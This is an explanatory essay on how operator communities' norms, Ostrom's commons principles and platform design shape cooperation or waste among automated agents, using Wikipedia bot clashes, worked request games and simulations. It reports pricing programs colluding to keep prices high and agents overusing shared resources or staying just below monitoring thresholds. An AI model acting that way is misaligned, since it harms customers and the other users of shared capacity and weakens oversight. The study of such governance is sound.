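# How the norms of operator communities affect cooperation among AI agents

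## The question, and the terms it needs

Many websites, markets and computer networks contain automated programs that different people run for different purposes. The output of one program can help or cancel the output of another. Which of these happens may depend on the programs, but it may also depend on what their operators expect of one another and how quickly they answer complaints. Wikipedia is a convenient place to study this because it keeps a public history of its edits, and its volunteers have run editing programs, called bots, for more than twenty years.

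Two cases from the English-language Wikipedia show the range of outcomes. The first concerns redirects, pages that only forward the reader to an article's current title. When someone renames the article, its old redirects lead to a page that is now itself a redirect, and a bot can fix this by pointing them directly to the new title. In February 2009 an editor put spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and within five hours a bot called Xqbot had repaired a redirect to it. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces. DarknessBot, which belongs to a different volunteer but runs the same published code, then repaired that redirect and 24 others in a few minutes.

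The other case went less well. Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and it wrote each link in a long form that gives the name twice. FrescoBot's task was to shorten such links. It did so every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts, until someone raised the matter on a discussion page and a developer corrected the program. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) reconstructed both cases in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and found no fundamental disagreement between the developers of the two link bots about what should be done.

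Both pairs worked on the same Wikipedia, so their differences are not evidence about communities. Only the redirect bots had compatible targets. If the community matters in such cases, it affects whether anyone checks a new bot against the existing ones before it runs, and how long a clash lasts before the operator hears of it. The general question is whether the same agent technology can give efficient results under one community of operators and wasteful results under another.

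### Agents, operators and rules

An agent is software that acts on its own over time in some environment. It need not be intelligent. Xqbot is an agent, and so is an assistant built on a language model that buys goods for its owner. "Bot" is a narrower term for older, rule-following agents. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) compares bots on thirteen Wikipedias and defines a bot as a program that is "persistent, autonomous, and reactive".

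An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. Adam Shoreland (username Addshore) operates Addbot, and Wikipedia's bot policy makes operators responsible for their bots' edits and for repairing any damage. Geiger and Halfaker go further and treat bot and developer as a single unit, since the developer also argues for the bot before it runs and fixes its bugs afterwards. The choice of unit matters because norms can affect a program alone only through its code. If the unit includes the operator, and the operator reads a complaint about a faulty bot and switches it off the next day, the system works fairly well.

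The operator community is the operators active in one environment and the people who make and enforce its rules. On the English Wikipedia, these are the bot owners, the Bot Approvals Group (a volunteer committee that vets each proposed task) and the administrators, who can block a malfunctioning bot. A shared ecosystem is an environment in which the agents of many independent operators affect one another. Examples are the English Wikipedia and an online marketplace where rival sellers each use a pricing program.

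A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold by approval, disapproval or a sense of obligation. It can be written down and still be a norm. For example, the bot policy records a "generally-accepted norm" that no bot should make more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. A written rule, as the term is used here, is one that a community has formally adopted, usually with a penalty attached. The same policy prohibits unapproved bots and lets any administrator block them on sight. The three-revert rule in Wikipedia's edit warring policy is also a written rule, and forbids an editor to make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. It suits heated disputes between people, but Mathbot and FrescoBot made only one or two reverts a month and never came near the limit.

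Some rules are built into the software, so they take effect without anyone having to remember them. A bot's operator can choose to add a parameter to each request that makes the bot slow down when the database servers fall behind. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, also has rules that nobody can opt out of. For example, an account can rename pages only once it is four days old and has made ten edits. Geiger and Halfaker quote a case study of the German Wikipedia in which Müller-Birn and colleagues warned that building a rule into the infrastructure makes it easier to enforce and harder to change.

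An institution is a set of rules and norms in actual use, together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them, so a written policy that nobody enforces does not qualify. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people govern shared resources, long used the term in her work. Bot approval on the English Wikipedia is an institution in this sense. An operator describes the task in public, a member of the Approvals Group typically allows a short trial, and other editors comment on the results. An administrator can still block the bot years later if it strays from the task.

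### Editions and reverts

A language edition is one of the separate Wikipedias, such as the German or the Japanese, each with its own editors and rules. In December 2026, 348 of them were active. The English edition's bot policy states that other languages may have different ones. Bots made about 15 percent of edits across the editions in 2014, according to figures cited by Tsvetkova and colleagues, and more than half in some small ones.

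A revert is an edit that undoes another edit by restoring a page to an earlier version. Wikipedia's help page on reverting includes partial restorations, but researchers often count only exact ones, because a computer can find those in any language. The computer reduces the full text of each version to a short code and looks for repeated codes. If a page reads A, then B, then A again, the third version reverts the second.

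The method detects reverts reliably, but it also catches a good deal of harmless work. DarknessBot's repair counts as a revert because it restored the wording the redirect had before Xqbot's edit. When one bot posts a notice that a page is locked and another removes it when the lock ends, the removal also counts. Bot-bot conflict occurs only when bots undo each other's work because their programs have incompatible goals, so a revert alone does not prove it.

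### What counts as cooperation and as waste

For this question, agents cooperate when they duplicate or undo little of one another's work and do not overuse shared capacity, and when their clashes end quickly. Waste is the opposite. Neither term implies anything about an agent's intentions.

Duplicated work is different from duplicated agents. Several bots can run the redirect code at once without any loss, because the first repair leaves nothing for the others to do. Spare agents can also take over when one fails. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, describes an outage of ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism. Other bots and human editors eventually caught up with the backlog, but more slowly than usual.

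Shared capacity includes server time, so the bot policy forbids bots to download large parts of the encyclopedia page by page when a ready-made copy exists. Shared capacity also includes human attention, so under the policy operators should run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for other people to review the edits.

One conflict between bots can undo more edits than another and still be repaired sooner. In July 2016 a bug in a bot called CyberBot II made it delete parts of references that another bot, AnomieBOT, kept restoring. The two reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on a single page in four days. Once other editors complained, the developer quickly switched the bot off and fixed the bug. Mathbot and FrescoBot produced about a tenth as many reverts over thirty months, but their conflict took much longer to repair.

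In the thirteen-edition study, Tsvetkova and colleagues call prolonged disagreement between bots inefficient, because it uses up resources, and also "inefficacious", because the job may never get done. The link bots' disagreement was mainly inefficient. Readers would see no difference, because a link written with its name twice looks the same on the page as one written with it once.

Smooth cooperation among agents can also harm everyone else. The 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues reports simulations in which pricing programs learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. In experiments with small markets, such programs often colluded more than human sellers did, and studies of petrol stations and online shops support the finding. Pricing programs that never undercut one another waste nothing by the measures above, but customers pay higher prices. *Multi-Agent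 Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists collusion as a separate failure from miscoordination, where agents have the same goal and still fail to cooperate, and conflict, where their goals differ.

Most clashes between Wikipedia's bots look like miscoordination. Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the study of thirteen Wikipedia editions, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots do not compete and that they follow the same rules towards the same goal. Norms that work for operators with a shared goal may not be enough for rivals.

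### Many operators or one

None of this arises in the same way when one company runs all the agents. Hammond and colleagues note that the multi-agent systems in use when they wrote were often highly controlled, as in automated warehouses. A warehouse owner can set one goal for every robot, rewrite their code and stop any that misbehave, so a clash is an engineering fault that the owner has the authority to fix. Xqbot's operator has no such power over DarknessBot. The two bots share their code but have different owners, and an ecosystem is shared when its agents have several independent owners.

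A company's team of agents can also enter a shared ecosystem, for instance when its purchasing agent bargains with a seller's agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents in a shared ecosystem may conflict even if each is faithful to its own operator, because the operators may want different things.

### Four explanations for a difference

If agents in one community undo far more of each other's work than agents in another, the operators' norms may be one cause. People in the second community may discuss new bots more thoroughly, watch them more closely, or feel obliged to stop them at the first complaint. Tsvetkova and colleagues lean toward this explanation in the thirteen-edition study, noting that every bot has a human designer and that "human artifacts embody human culture".

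A difference in the volume of activity could produce the same gap even if norms had no effect. If the chance of a clash per edit is equal in two communities, the one with ten times the edits will have ten times the clashes. Dividing by the number of edits may not fully correct for this, because a clash takes two agents and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. If every pair were equally likely to clash and every agent edited at the same rate, the larger community would have 110 times the clashes and eleven times the clashes per edit. Real bots do not mix so evenly, since many never edit the same pages, but having more agents on the same pages can still raise the number of clashes per edit.

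Communities also differ in how much of their work leads bots to overwrite one another however considerate their operators are. Geiger and Halfaker found that repairing redirects accounted for 45 percent of the reverts between bots in English articles but less than 2 percent in German ones. Comparing the two totals directly would therefore mean comparing different kinds of work.

The design of the platform may matter most. Until 2013, the text of each Wikipedia article included a list of links to the same article in other languages, and bots in each edition kept correcting those lists. Wikidata, a central database, then took over the links. The thirteen-edition study's data end before this change, but Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the change stopped the conflict they had measured, since bots that handled these links had caused most of it. If they are right, changing the platform ended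 the conflict without operators having to become more considerate.

A study can attribute a difference between communities to their norms only if the communities' agents run similar code on similar tasks, at a similar volume and on the same platform, and if it identifies clashes the same way in each community. The study also needs a separate record of what the norms are. Without that record, it would be attributing to norms any difference that the other three explanations don't account for.

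Wikipedia's editions meet some of these conditions. They share their software, and some of the busiest link bots worked in all thirteen editions in the study. But such a bot has the same operator in every edition, so the host community's rules and enforcement change from one edition to the next while the operator's habits stay the same. The editions are also not independent, because when someone renamed an article in one, link bots had to update the others.

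A study can also control for too much. A limit of twenty edits a minute works by lowering the volume of edits, and an approval process changes the mix of tasks. A study that controls for volume and tasks will miss these effects and make norms look weaker than they are. Frequent clashes may also lead a community to adopt strict rules, so the two may occur together even where the rules work. Better evidence would come from a rule that changed on a known date while the bots and their tasks stayed the same, or from an experiment that randomly assigned different rules to otherwise similar groups.

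## Why shared resources are wasted, and how rules and norms prevent it

A common-pool resource is one where whatever one user takes is gone for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. Fishing grounds are an example, and so are Wikipedia's server time and the attention of its human reviewers. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) sorts goods by how far they have each of these two properties. Food is a private good because eating uses it up and a shop can easily withhold it from people who don't pay. A weather forecast is a public good because nobody can use it up and it is hard to withhold. Wikipedia's text is close to a public good, since one reader takes nothing from the next, but the servers that deliver it are a common-pool resource. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) lists other common-pool resources in computing, including battery power, processor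 time, memory and bandwidth.

### Open access and governed commons

The best-known argument that people will inevitably overuse such resources is in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but shares the loss from extra grazing with all the others, so he benefits overall. The same is true of each further animal and of every other herdsman, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

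The same reasoning largely applies to software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out well before the daily reset and all tasks stall, including those of light users.

Ostrom accepted that this can happen but denied that users are always trapped. Investigators keep prisoners apart so that they cannot agree on a story, but the users of a pasture may be able to meet, talk and change the rules, depending on the case. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates the objection as a distinction between open access, where anyone may take any amount, and a commons, which a bounded community governs by its own rules. Hardin's pasture was open access. His later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The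 Tragedy of the Commons*, confines the claim to an "unmanaged commons". Pitt and Mertzani point out that Ostrom's work did not refute Hardin's model, since people do sometimes behave as it predicts.

The remaining dispute is about who makes the rules. If users can make and enforce their own, a shared resource doesn't need a private owner or a government to protect it.

### The eight design principles

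Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common. Her team found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, but she gave up the search because what worked in one place did not work in another. She then looked for more general features that long-lasting commons shared and failed ones lacked, and these became her eight design principles. The fishers and farmers who set up these systems did not have the principles in mind. None of the principles specifies a particular limit, such as twenty edits a minute.

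The table gives each principle with a counterpart for people who run agents.

| Principle | In long-lasting commons | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Rules on who may run an agent, which accounts belong to which operator, and which servers or pages the rules cover |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | Limits suit the place, and those who benefit more contribute more | Request limits that tighten when servers are busy; heavy users pay or help with maintenance |
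| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected can help make and change the rules | Operators, and people whose work the agents affect, take part in setting limits |
| 4. Monitoring | Users, or people answerable to them, watch both the users and the resource | Public activity logs for each operator, and measurements of server load and review backlogs |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and grow with repetition | A warning, then a slower rate, then suspension, then a ban |
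| 6. Conflict resolution | Disputes get a quick, cheap, local hearing | A place where complaints reach the operator, and someone who can decide |
| 7. Right to organise | The government recognises the users' right to make rules | The platform's owner and the state leave the community room to govern its agents |
| 8. Nested layers | Local bodies work within larger ones | Agreements about one task sit within a site's bot rules, and those within rules shared by several sites |

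Several rows require people even if software handles most of the tasks. For instance, software can log every request, but a person has to judge whether an unusually heavy user had a good reason.

Ostrom and her colleagues also built a general framework for comparing cases, called Institutional Analysis and Development. It centres on an "action situation", in which people in particular positions choose among the actions available to them, given their information and the payoffs. Three groups of outside factors affect this situation: physical conditions, the attributes of the community, and the rules in actual use. For agents, the platform and the type of task count as physical conditions, so the framework separates them from the operators' norms.

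The rules come in seven types, each governing one part of the situation. Boundary rules determine who takes part, position rules determine which roles exist, and choice rules determine what someone in a role may do. Information rules determine who learns what, and scope rules determine which outcomes people may affect. Aggregation rules combine several people's decisions into one, for example by majority vote, and payoff rules set rewards and penalties. A server that refuses an operator's eleventh request has the same effect as a choice rule limiting operators to ten, but nobody has to detect or punish violations.

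### A worked example

Suppose ten operators share a service with a capacity of 100 requests a round, and each sends either 10 or 20. A request is worth 1 to its sender while the total load is 100 or less. Above that the service slows down, and a request is worth

1 − (load − 100)/125.

If all ten operators hold back and send 10 requests each, each earns 10. If all send 20, the load is 200, each request is worth only 0.2, and each operator earns 4. But if only one operator sends 20, the load is 110, each request is worth 0.92, and that operator earns 18.4.

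| Other operators who send 20 | Earnings from sending 10 | Earnings from sending 20 | Gain from heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Each operator does better by being a heavy user, whatever the others do, so operators who care only about their own requests will all send 20 and earn 4 each. A single heavy user raises the group's total, though, because that operator gains 8.4 while the other nine lose 0.8 each, or 7.2 altogether. The total drops below its original 100 only once there are three heavy users, and it is 40 when all ten are. A complaint about a single heavy user would therefore be about fairness more than waste.

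Now suppose the operators have a norm against sending 20. Breaking it costs an operator something in guilt or in other people's disapproval. Call this felt cost *c* and measure it in the same units as the earnings. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects the heavy use and *F* the loss from the penalty that follows. Restraint by all ten holds if

*c* + *pF* ≥ 8.4.

An operator suspended for three rounds loses three rounds of a restrained operator's normal earnings, which are 10 a round, so *F* is 30. With no felt cost, *p* must be at least 8.4/30, or 28 percent. The same threshold applies to an operator who always sends 20 and accepts the suspensions. At 28 percent detection, this operator earns 18.4 in each active round but is suspended for an average of 0.84 rounds per active round. Earning 18.4 over 1.84 rounds averages 10 a round, the same as a restrained operator earns.

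Norms and enforcement can replace each other here. A felt cost of 3 lowers the necessary detection rate to 18 percent, a felt cost of 5.4 lowers it to 10 percent, and at 8.4 nobody has to check. If detection means inspecting operators' logs at random, a community with no norm must inspect an average of 2.8 operators a round, while one with a felt cost of 5.4 must inspect an average of one. The number of penalties is therefore a poor measure of a community's norms, because penalties may be rare both where the norm is strong and where there is no enforcement.

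The formula treats the felt cost as fixed, which is probably wrong. Penalties can weaken it. Ostrom cites experiments in which rules imposed from outside crowded out voluntary restraint. The felt cost may also depend on what other people do. Econlib's entry describes how a few selfish users gain an advantage, and some of the others then notice they are losing out and stop restraining themselves.

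To include this in the request game, suppose the felt cost is 9 when all nine other operators hold back and falls by 1 for each who doesn't, and that there are no penalties. With two heavy users among the others, the felt cost is 7 and the gain from joining them is 6.8, so an operator still holds back. With four, the felt cost is 5 and the gain is 5.2, so the operator joins in, and the rest follow. In principle, two communities of ten operators with identical agents and the same service could therefore settle at 10 each or at 4 each, depending on how many operators held back at the start.

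### What hidden identities do

The calculation so far assumes that the community knows which operator sent each request. But an operator with two accounts can send 10 requests from each, and a monitor who counts by account will see two restrained users. If the monitor can link the accounts only half the time, inspecting 28 percent of operators gives a detection rate of 14 percent, and the expected penalty falls from 8.4 to 4.2. The felt cost must then make up the other 4.2, or the suspension must last six rounds instead of three.

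Operators can also weaken the penalty by opening new accounts. An operator who can return under another name after one round loses 10 instead of 30, so the detection rate would have to reach 84 percent for the penalty to work. If the operator can return at once, no detection rate is high enough.

Graduated sanctions are especially vulnerable to offenders who can return under a new name, because they depend on a record of past offences. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives an example with two players. Both serve one year in jail if they cooperate and two if they defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years, so each player is always better off defecting. Harré then adds a penalty of λ*k* years for each defection, where *k* is the player's current count of defections and λ sets the severity. Once λ*k* exceeds one year, cooperating is better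 whatever the other player does. With λ at 0.4, a player with a clean record gets no extra time for defecting, while a player with three defections on record would get an extra 1.2 years. Starting low forgives early mistakes, but a player who can return under a new name goes back to a count of zero and is again better off defecting.

### Overuse and coordination failure

Each operator in the request game knows what the others want and still gains by taking more. Mathbot and FrescoBot had a different problem. Their link formats clashed, although their developers did not really disagree.

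Suppose two operators each pick one of two link formats, and each earns 1 if the formats match and nothing if they clash. If neither knows what the other will pick, they clash half the time. Fining both of them 5 for every clash doesn't reduce the clashes, because they already wanted to match and still can't tell which format the other will pick. If one of them announces a format, the clashes stop, and no one has to enforce the choice because neither operator gains by switching.

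Reid and colleagues likewise propose different remedies for the two problems. Agents from two organisations may interpret a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" differently, so the report recommends agreed definitions, common message formats and joint testing. It recommends quotas, prices and automatic cut-offs for overused resources.

Penalties can sometimes help prevent coordination failure. Checking for existing bots before launching a new one takes the operator's time, but a clash also takes the time of whoever has to notice it and complain. Operators may therefore check too little, and a penalty for skipping the check could help. When operators agree that they need a common format but each prefers their own, they need a way to decide more than they need monitoring or sanctions. The third and sixth design principles address this need.

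### The principles as software

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses the first six design principles as logical rules for software agents. It uses the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given time from the events so far. The rules distinguish between what an agent can physically do, what it is allowed to do, and what counts officially. For example, any agent can take from the common pool, but a request for a share counts only if it comes from a member that is not under sanction and has not already made a request in that round.

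In a round of their simulation with all six principles in force, the members vote on whether to share out the resource by queue or by ration. They request shares, and an agent in the role of "head" allocates them. Each agent then takes some of the resource, possibly more than its allocation. A monitor, who is also a member, inspects some of the others and reports violations to the head. A first offence bars an agent from requesting resources for five rounds, a second for ten and a third for fifteen, and after that the agent loses its membership. Agents can appeal, and an appeal succeeds if the monitor has not reported the agent in the previous 30 rounds.

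The researchers simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders who shared a pool of up to 10,000 units. The pool refilled at a rate that changed every 50 rounds. They ran each set-up 100 times, with up to 500 rounds per run, and added the principles step by step.

In the first tests, all members obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders took resources illicitly. With clear boundaries alone, the pool ran dry after about 140 rounds. When allocation rules were added, only a fifth of the groups lasted more than twice that long. When members could also vote on the allocation method, every group lasted to the end. Members could switch to rationing as soon as the pool ran low, whereas the outside authority in the other runs reviewed the method only every 50 rounds.

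In a harder test, half the members could take up to 20 percent more than their allocation, and some members also made honest mistakes. With the first three principles, the agents together obtained 38 percent of the theoretical maximum. Monitoring raised this to 50 percent, but more than half the members were expelled, because a single reported offence meant exclusion and many offences were mistakes. Graduated sanctions raised the figure to 77 percent, and appeals raised it to 79 percent.

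Frequent inspection, however, used about 500 units a round, when the members' own demand in normal times was about 4,500. When all the members were obedient, the first three principles alone gave 99 percent of the maximum, and adding frequent inspection emptied the pool in every run and cut the result to 20 percent. When half the members cheated, the same inspections raised the result from 30 to 65 percent. This is the same trade-off between norms and enforcement as in the request game, but here it includes the resources that enforcement uses.

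The simulation by Pitt and colleagues shows that the six principles can work as code in a closed population whose members have fixed identities. It does not support their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions, because obedient members needed only three of them and some of the success comes from the assumptions. Inspections always reveal exactly how much an agent took. Agents can become more obedient after a sanction because the researchers programmed them to. An expelled member can never rejoin, even as a copy or through a new account. The simulation also has no operators, and its closest equivalent to a norm is the share of obedient agents, which the researchers chose.

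### Where the analogy is weak

An operator can easily copy an agent, whereas a herdsman cannot copy himself to collect another ration or cast another vote. If every agent received a ration and a vote, whoever ran the most copies would benefit most. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that more than 770,000 agents were registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that about 12 percent of them were active in the period studied. A community can learn little from such figures about how many people are behind the agents. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's reputation is useful only if the agent's identity persists. The boundaries in the first design principle therefore have to apply to operators, and each account has to be traceable to one of them. This makes it harder for operators to take part anonymously, and some honest operators may have reasons to do so.

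Agents are also much faster than the people who govern them. Harré estimates that software agents adapt within milliseconds, people within days or weeks, and institutional rules within months or years. If the request game had one round a second and someone checked the logs only every 1,000 rounds, a heavy user could gain 8,400 in under 17 minutes. Even if detection were certain, a suspension would have to last 840 rounds to cancel that gain, so a three-round suspension would hardly matter.

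Automatic limits can act as fast as the agents do, and because servers already record requests, monitoring them may take far less work than patrolling a forest. But automation fits some of the principles better than others. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic cut-offs whose exact triggers stay secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. This secrecy makes it hard for operators to help set the limits, because they are not allowed to know them either. Other shared resources, such as reviewers' attention, are harder to meter than requests.

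The analogy is probably weakest where operators never meet. People who share an irrigation canal see one another often, so a neighbour's disapproval can affect them repeatedly. Agents on an open network may belong to strangers connected only by shared protocols, as Ruan describes. This gives some reason for concern, because Ostrom found in *Beyond Markets and States* that Hardin's prediction roughly holds when people do not know one another's reputations and cannot communicate. Earlier computer models offer limited guidance here. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, points out that the earlier governance systems it reviews assume a single owner who can impose rules on every agent.

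Reid and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary restraint does not work for shared resources, because less considerate competitors quickly take what a restrained organisation leaves. This is true in the request game when the felt cost is zero and nobody enforces a limit. The same conclusion does not follow for operators who know one another and would be embarrassed by a complaint.

Even a strong norm among operators must be passed on to their agents. A rule-following bot whose code limits it to 10 requests will send 10. An agent built on a language model may have only a general instruction to use the service considerately, and Reid and colleagues warn that such agents can overlook a goal that nobody spelled out, or weigh it differently than their operators intended. If the agent then sent too many requests, the operator would face disapproval only afterwards.

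## What studies of human commons and polycentric governance found

Researchers have tested self-governance by comparing real communities that share water, forests or fish. They have also built small commons in laboratories, where they can keep the rules the same and see what else makes a difference.

### Police, canals and forests

In the 1970s many reformers wanted American cities to merge their small police departments into a few large ones. They expected large departments to be cheaper and small ones to duplicate each other's work. Ostrom and her colleagues compared large and small departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The researchers found no case in which a large centralised department did better than the small ones across several indicators.

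A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. For services that officers deliver directly to residents, the most efficient departments got more done with the same resources in areas that had many departments. Areas with only a few providers were more efficient at radio communication and crime laboratory work. Wikidata fits the same pattern, since it centralised the language links while many volunteers went on running bots.

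The first comparison of irrigation systems was small, covering 47 that Shui Yan Tang took from published case studies. Farmers managed 25 of them, and 18 of those (72 percent) performed well. Government agencies managed 12. Ostrom writes that seven of these performed well, which would be 58 percent, but she gives the share as 40 percent. With so few systems, chance could explain the gap between farmer and agency management whichever figure is right.

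Irrigation systems in Nepal provide better evidence. Ostrom's colleagues coded existing descriptions of them, then visited the systems to check the data and fill in gaps. Wai Fung Lam compared the systems' physical condition, crop yields and water supply at the far end of the canals. After he adjusted for environmental differences, the systems that farmers governed did significantly better on all three measures than those the government ran. The database later grew to 229 systems, and the result held. Farmers in the self-governed systems meet every year, agree on rules, appoint monitors and penalise rule-breakers. But nobody assigned canals to farmers or agencies at random. If agencies took on sites that were more difficult in ways the researchers did not measure, that would explain some of the gap.

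Tanya Hayes compared foresters' ratings of vegetation density in 76 legally protected forests and 87 others, and found no significant difference. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found that forests were denser where users monitored more, even after allowing for how much each group depended on the forest, whether it had a formal organisation and how strong its social ties were.

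The direction of cause is less clear. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) cites a study of 95 community forests in India in which the forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers hire guards after a forest has declined. In another Indian study, from Kumaon, forests were in better condition where villages had employed a guard for more months.

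Whom the guards answer to may also matter. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with paid guards. At Jylachitti, each household contributed to the guards' pay, and the users supervised them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood. But this is only one pair of forests, and the Dhulikhel municipality had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. People there may have ignored the rules because they thought them unreasonable.

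### Testing the design principles

Cox and colleagues also ran the main test of the eight design principles. They reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases, recording whether each commons had succeeded over the long term and which principles it followed. Three of the principles have two parts, so they coded eleven features. The table shows how many commons succeeded with and without each feature. The totals differ because many case studies lacked information on some features.

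| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear rules on who is a user | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 1B. Clear limits of the resource | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2B. Users contribute in proportion to what they get | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3. Users help make the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
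| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 6. Quick, cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Every feature was associated with success. The link was strongest for accountable monitors and weakest for nested layers, the only feature whose link was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The most common objection concerned boundaries. Herders in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping grazing areas as they need them, so a fixed list of users would not suit them. Some critics also doubted that sanctions are needed where social ties are strong. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers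 preferred to spend their time reaching agreement about water rather than setting penalties.

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) looked for combinations of features associated with success. They recoded 69 of the same cases, so their study is not an independent test. Successful commons had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones, and no single feature was enough for success. Both parts of the second principle, fit with local conditions and proportional contributions, were common in successes and rare in failures for all three types of resource studied. Adding graduated sanctions further improved the odds of success, although Cox and colleagues had found only moderate support for sanctions alone.

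The other features mattered more for some resources than for others. Clear rules about who may fish were important for fisheries, where the fish move and boats are hard to watch. Monitoring was more important for canals and forests. A farmer at the end of a canal who gets no water only has to look upstream to see why. Server requests are probably easier to monitor than fishing, as canal water is, since the server records which account sent each one.

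These combinations are tentative. Eleven features, each present or absent, can combine in 2,048 ways, and Baggio and colleagues had complete information on only 27 cases. The exact combinations changed when they filled the gaps first with "absent" and then with "present".

How researchers choose their cases also affects the results. Suppose 80 percent of all commons have monitors, and monitors make no difference to whether a commons survives. A researcher who visits only surviving commons will find monitors in 80 percent of them and may conclude that monitors help. Ostrom avoided this error by comparing lasting commons with failed ones, and Cox and colleagues included failures too. But many failures probably leave no record, because researchers are unlikely to study a group that falls apart in its second year.

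Unrecorded failures make commons look more successful than they are. Suppose that for each failure in the first row of the table, four more went unrecorded, both among commons with clear user rules and among those without. The success rate would then fall from 79 to 44 percent with clear rules and from 8 to 2 percent without them. Commons with clear rules would still succeed more often, but most of them would fail. If researchers were also more likely to write about failures that lacked clear rules, the link between clear rules and success would look stronger than it is.

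Cases must also contain enough information to code. Ostrom's team screened over 500 case studies to get usable data on 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of fishers. The people who provided the information usually knew the outcome, and someone explaining why a fishery collapsed has a reason to mention that it had no monitors.

Barnett et al. (2020) point out in *Defining Success in the Commons* that researchers have no agreed definition of success, and that a result may be a success for some users and not for others. Cox and colleagues judged success by long-term environmental management. Baggio and colleagues also required an absence of conflict and distrust, so their definition may account for some of the link between success and features such as conflict resolution.

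### Commons in the laboratory

Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker avoided many of these problems by creating a commons in the laboratory. Eight players each divided a stock of tokens between a market with a fixed return and a common pool, where the return per token fell as the group put in more. After each round they learned the group's total but not what each player had put in.

The group earned most with 36 tokens in the pool, while self-interested players should put in 64. The reason is as follows. Let *X* be the group's total. In suitable units, a token in the pool earns 72 − *X* more than a token in the fixed market, so the group gains

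*X*(72 − *X*),

which is highest at *X* = 36, where it equals 1,296. A player with *x* tokens in the pool gets *x*(72 − *X*). One more token earns that player about 72 − *X*, but it also takes 1 from the return on each of the *x* tokens already there. The player therefore stops when *x* = 72 − *X*. With eight identical players, *X* is 8*x*, so each puts in 8 tokens and the total is 64. The group then gains only 512, or about 40 percent of the maximum.

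Real players who could not communicate did even worse than this. After ten rounds, the researchers let some groups talk face to face before each player returned to a terminal to decide in private. Nobody could enforce a promise, so the prediction for self-interested players was still 64. But players used the conversations to work out a good total and agree on shares. They often kept their promises, and when the total came in too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was. The groups' earnings rose substantially.

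Penalties without discussion worked less well. When players could pay a fee to fine one another, they took less from the pool, but they used fines so heavily that the cost outweighed the benefit. Some players who had taken little were also fined, apparently in revenge by players who had been fined themselves. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines did best. They earned 90 percent of the optimum even after paying for the fines, and few players broke the agreement. These groups had chosen to have fines, though, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

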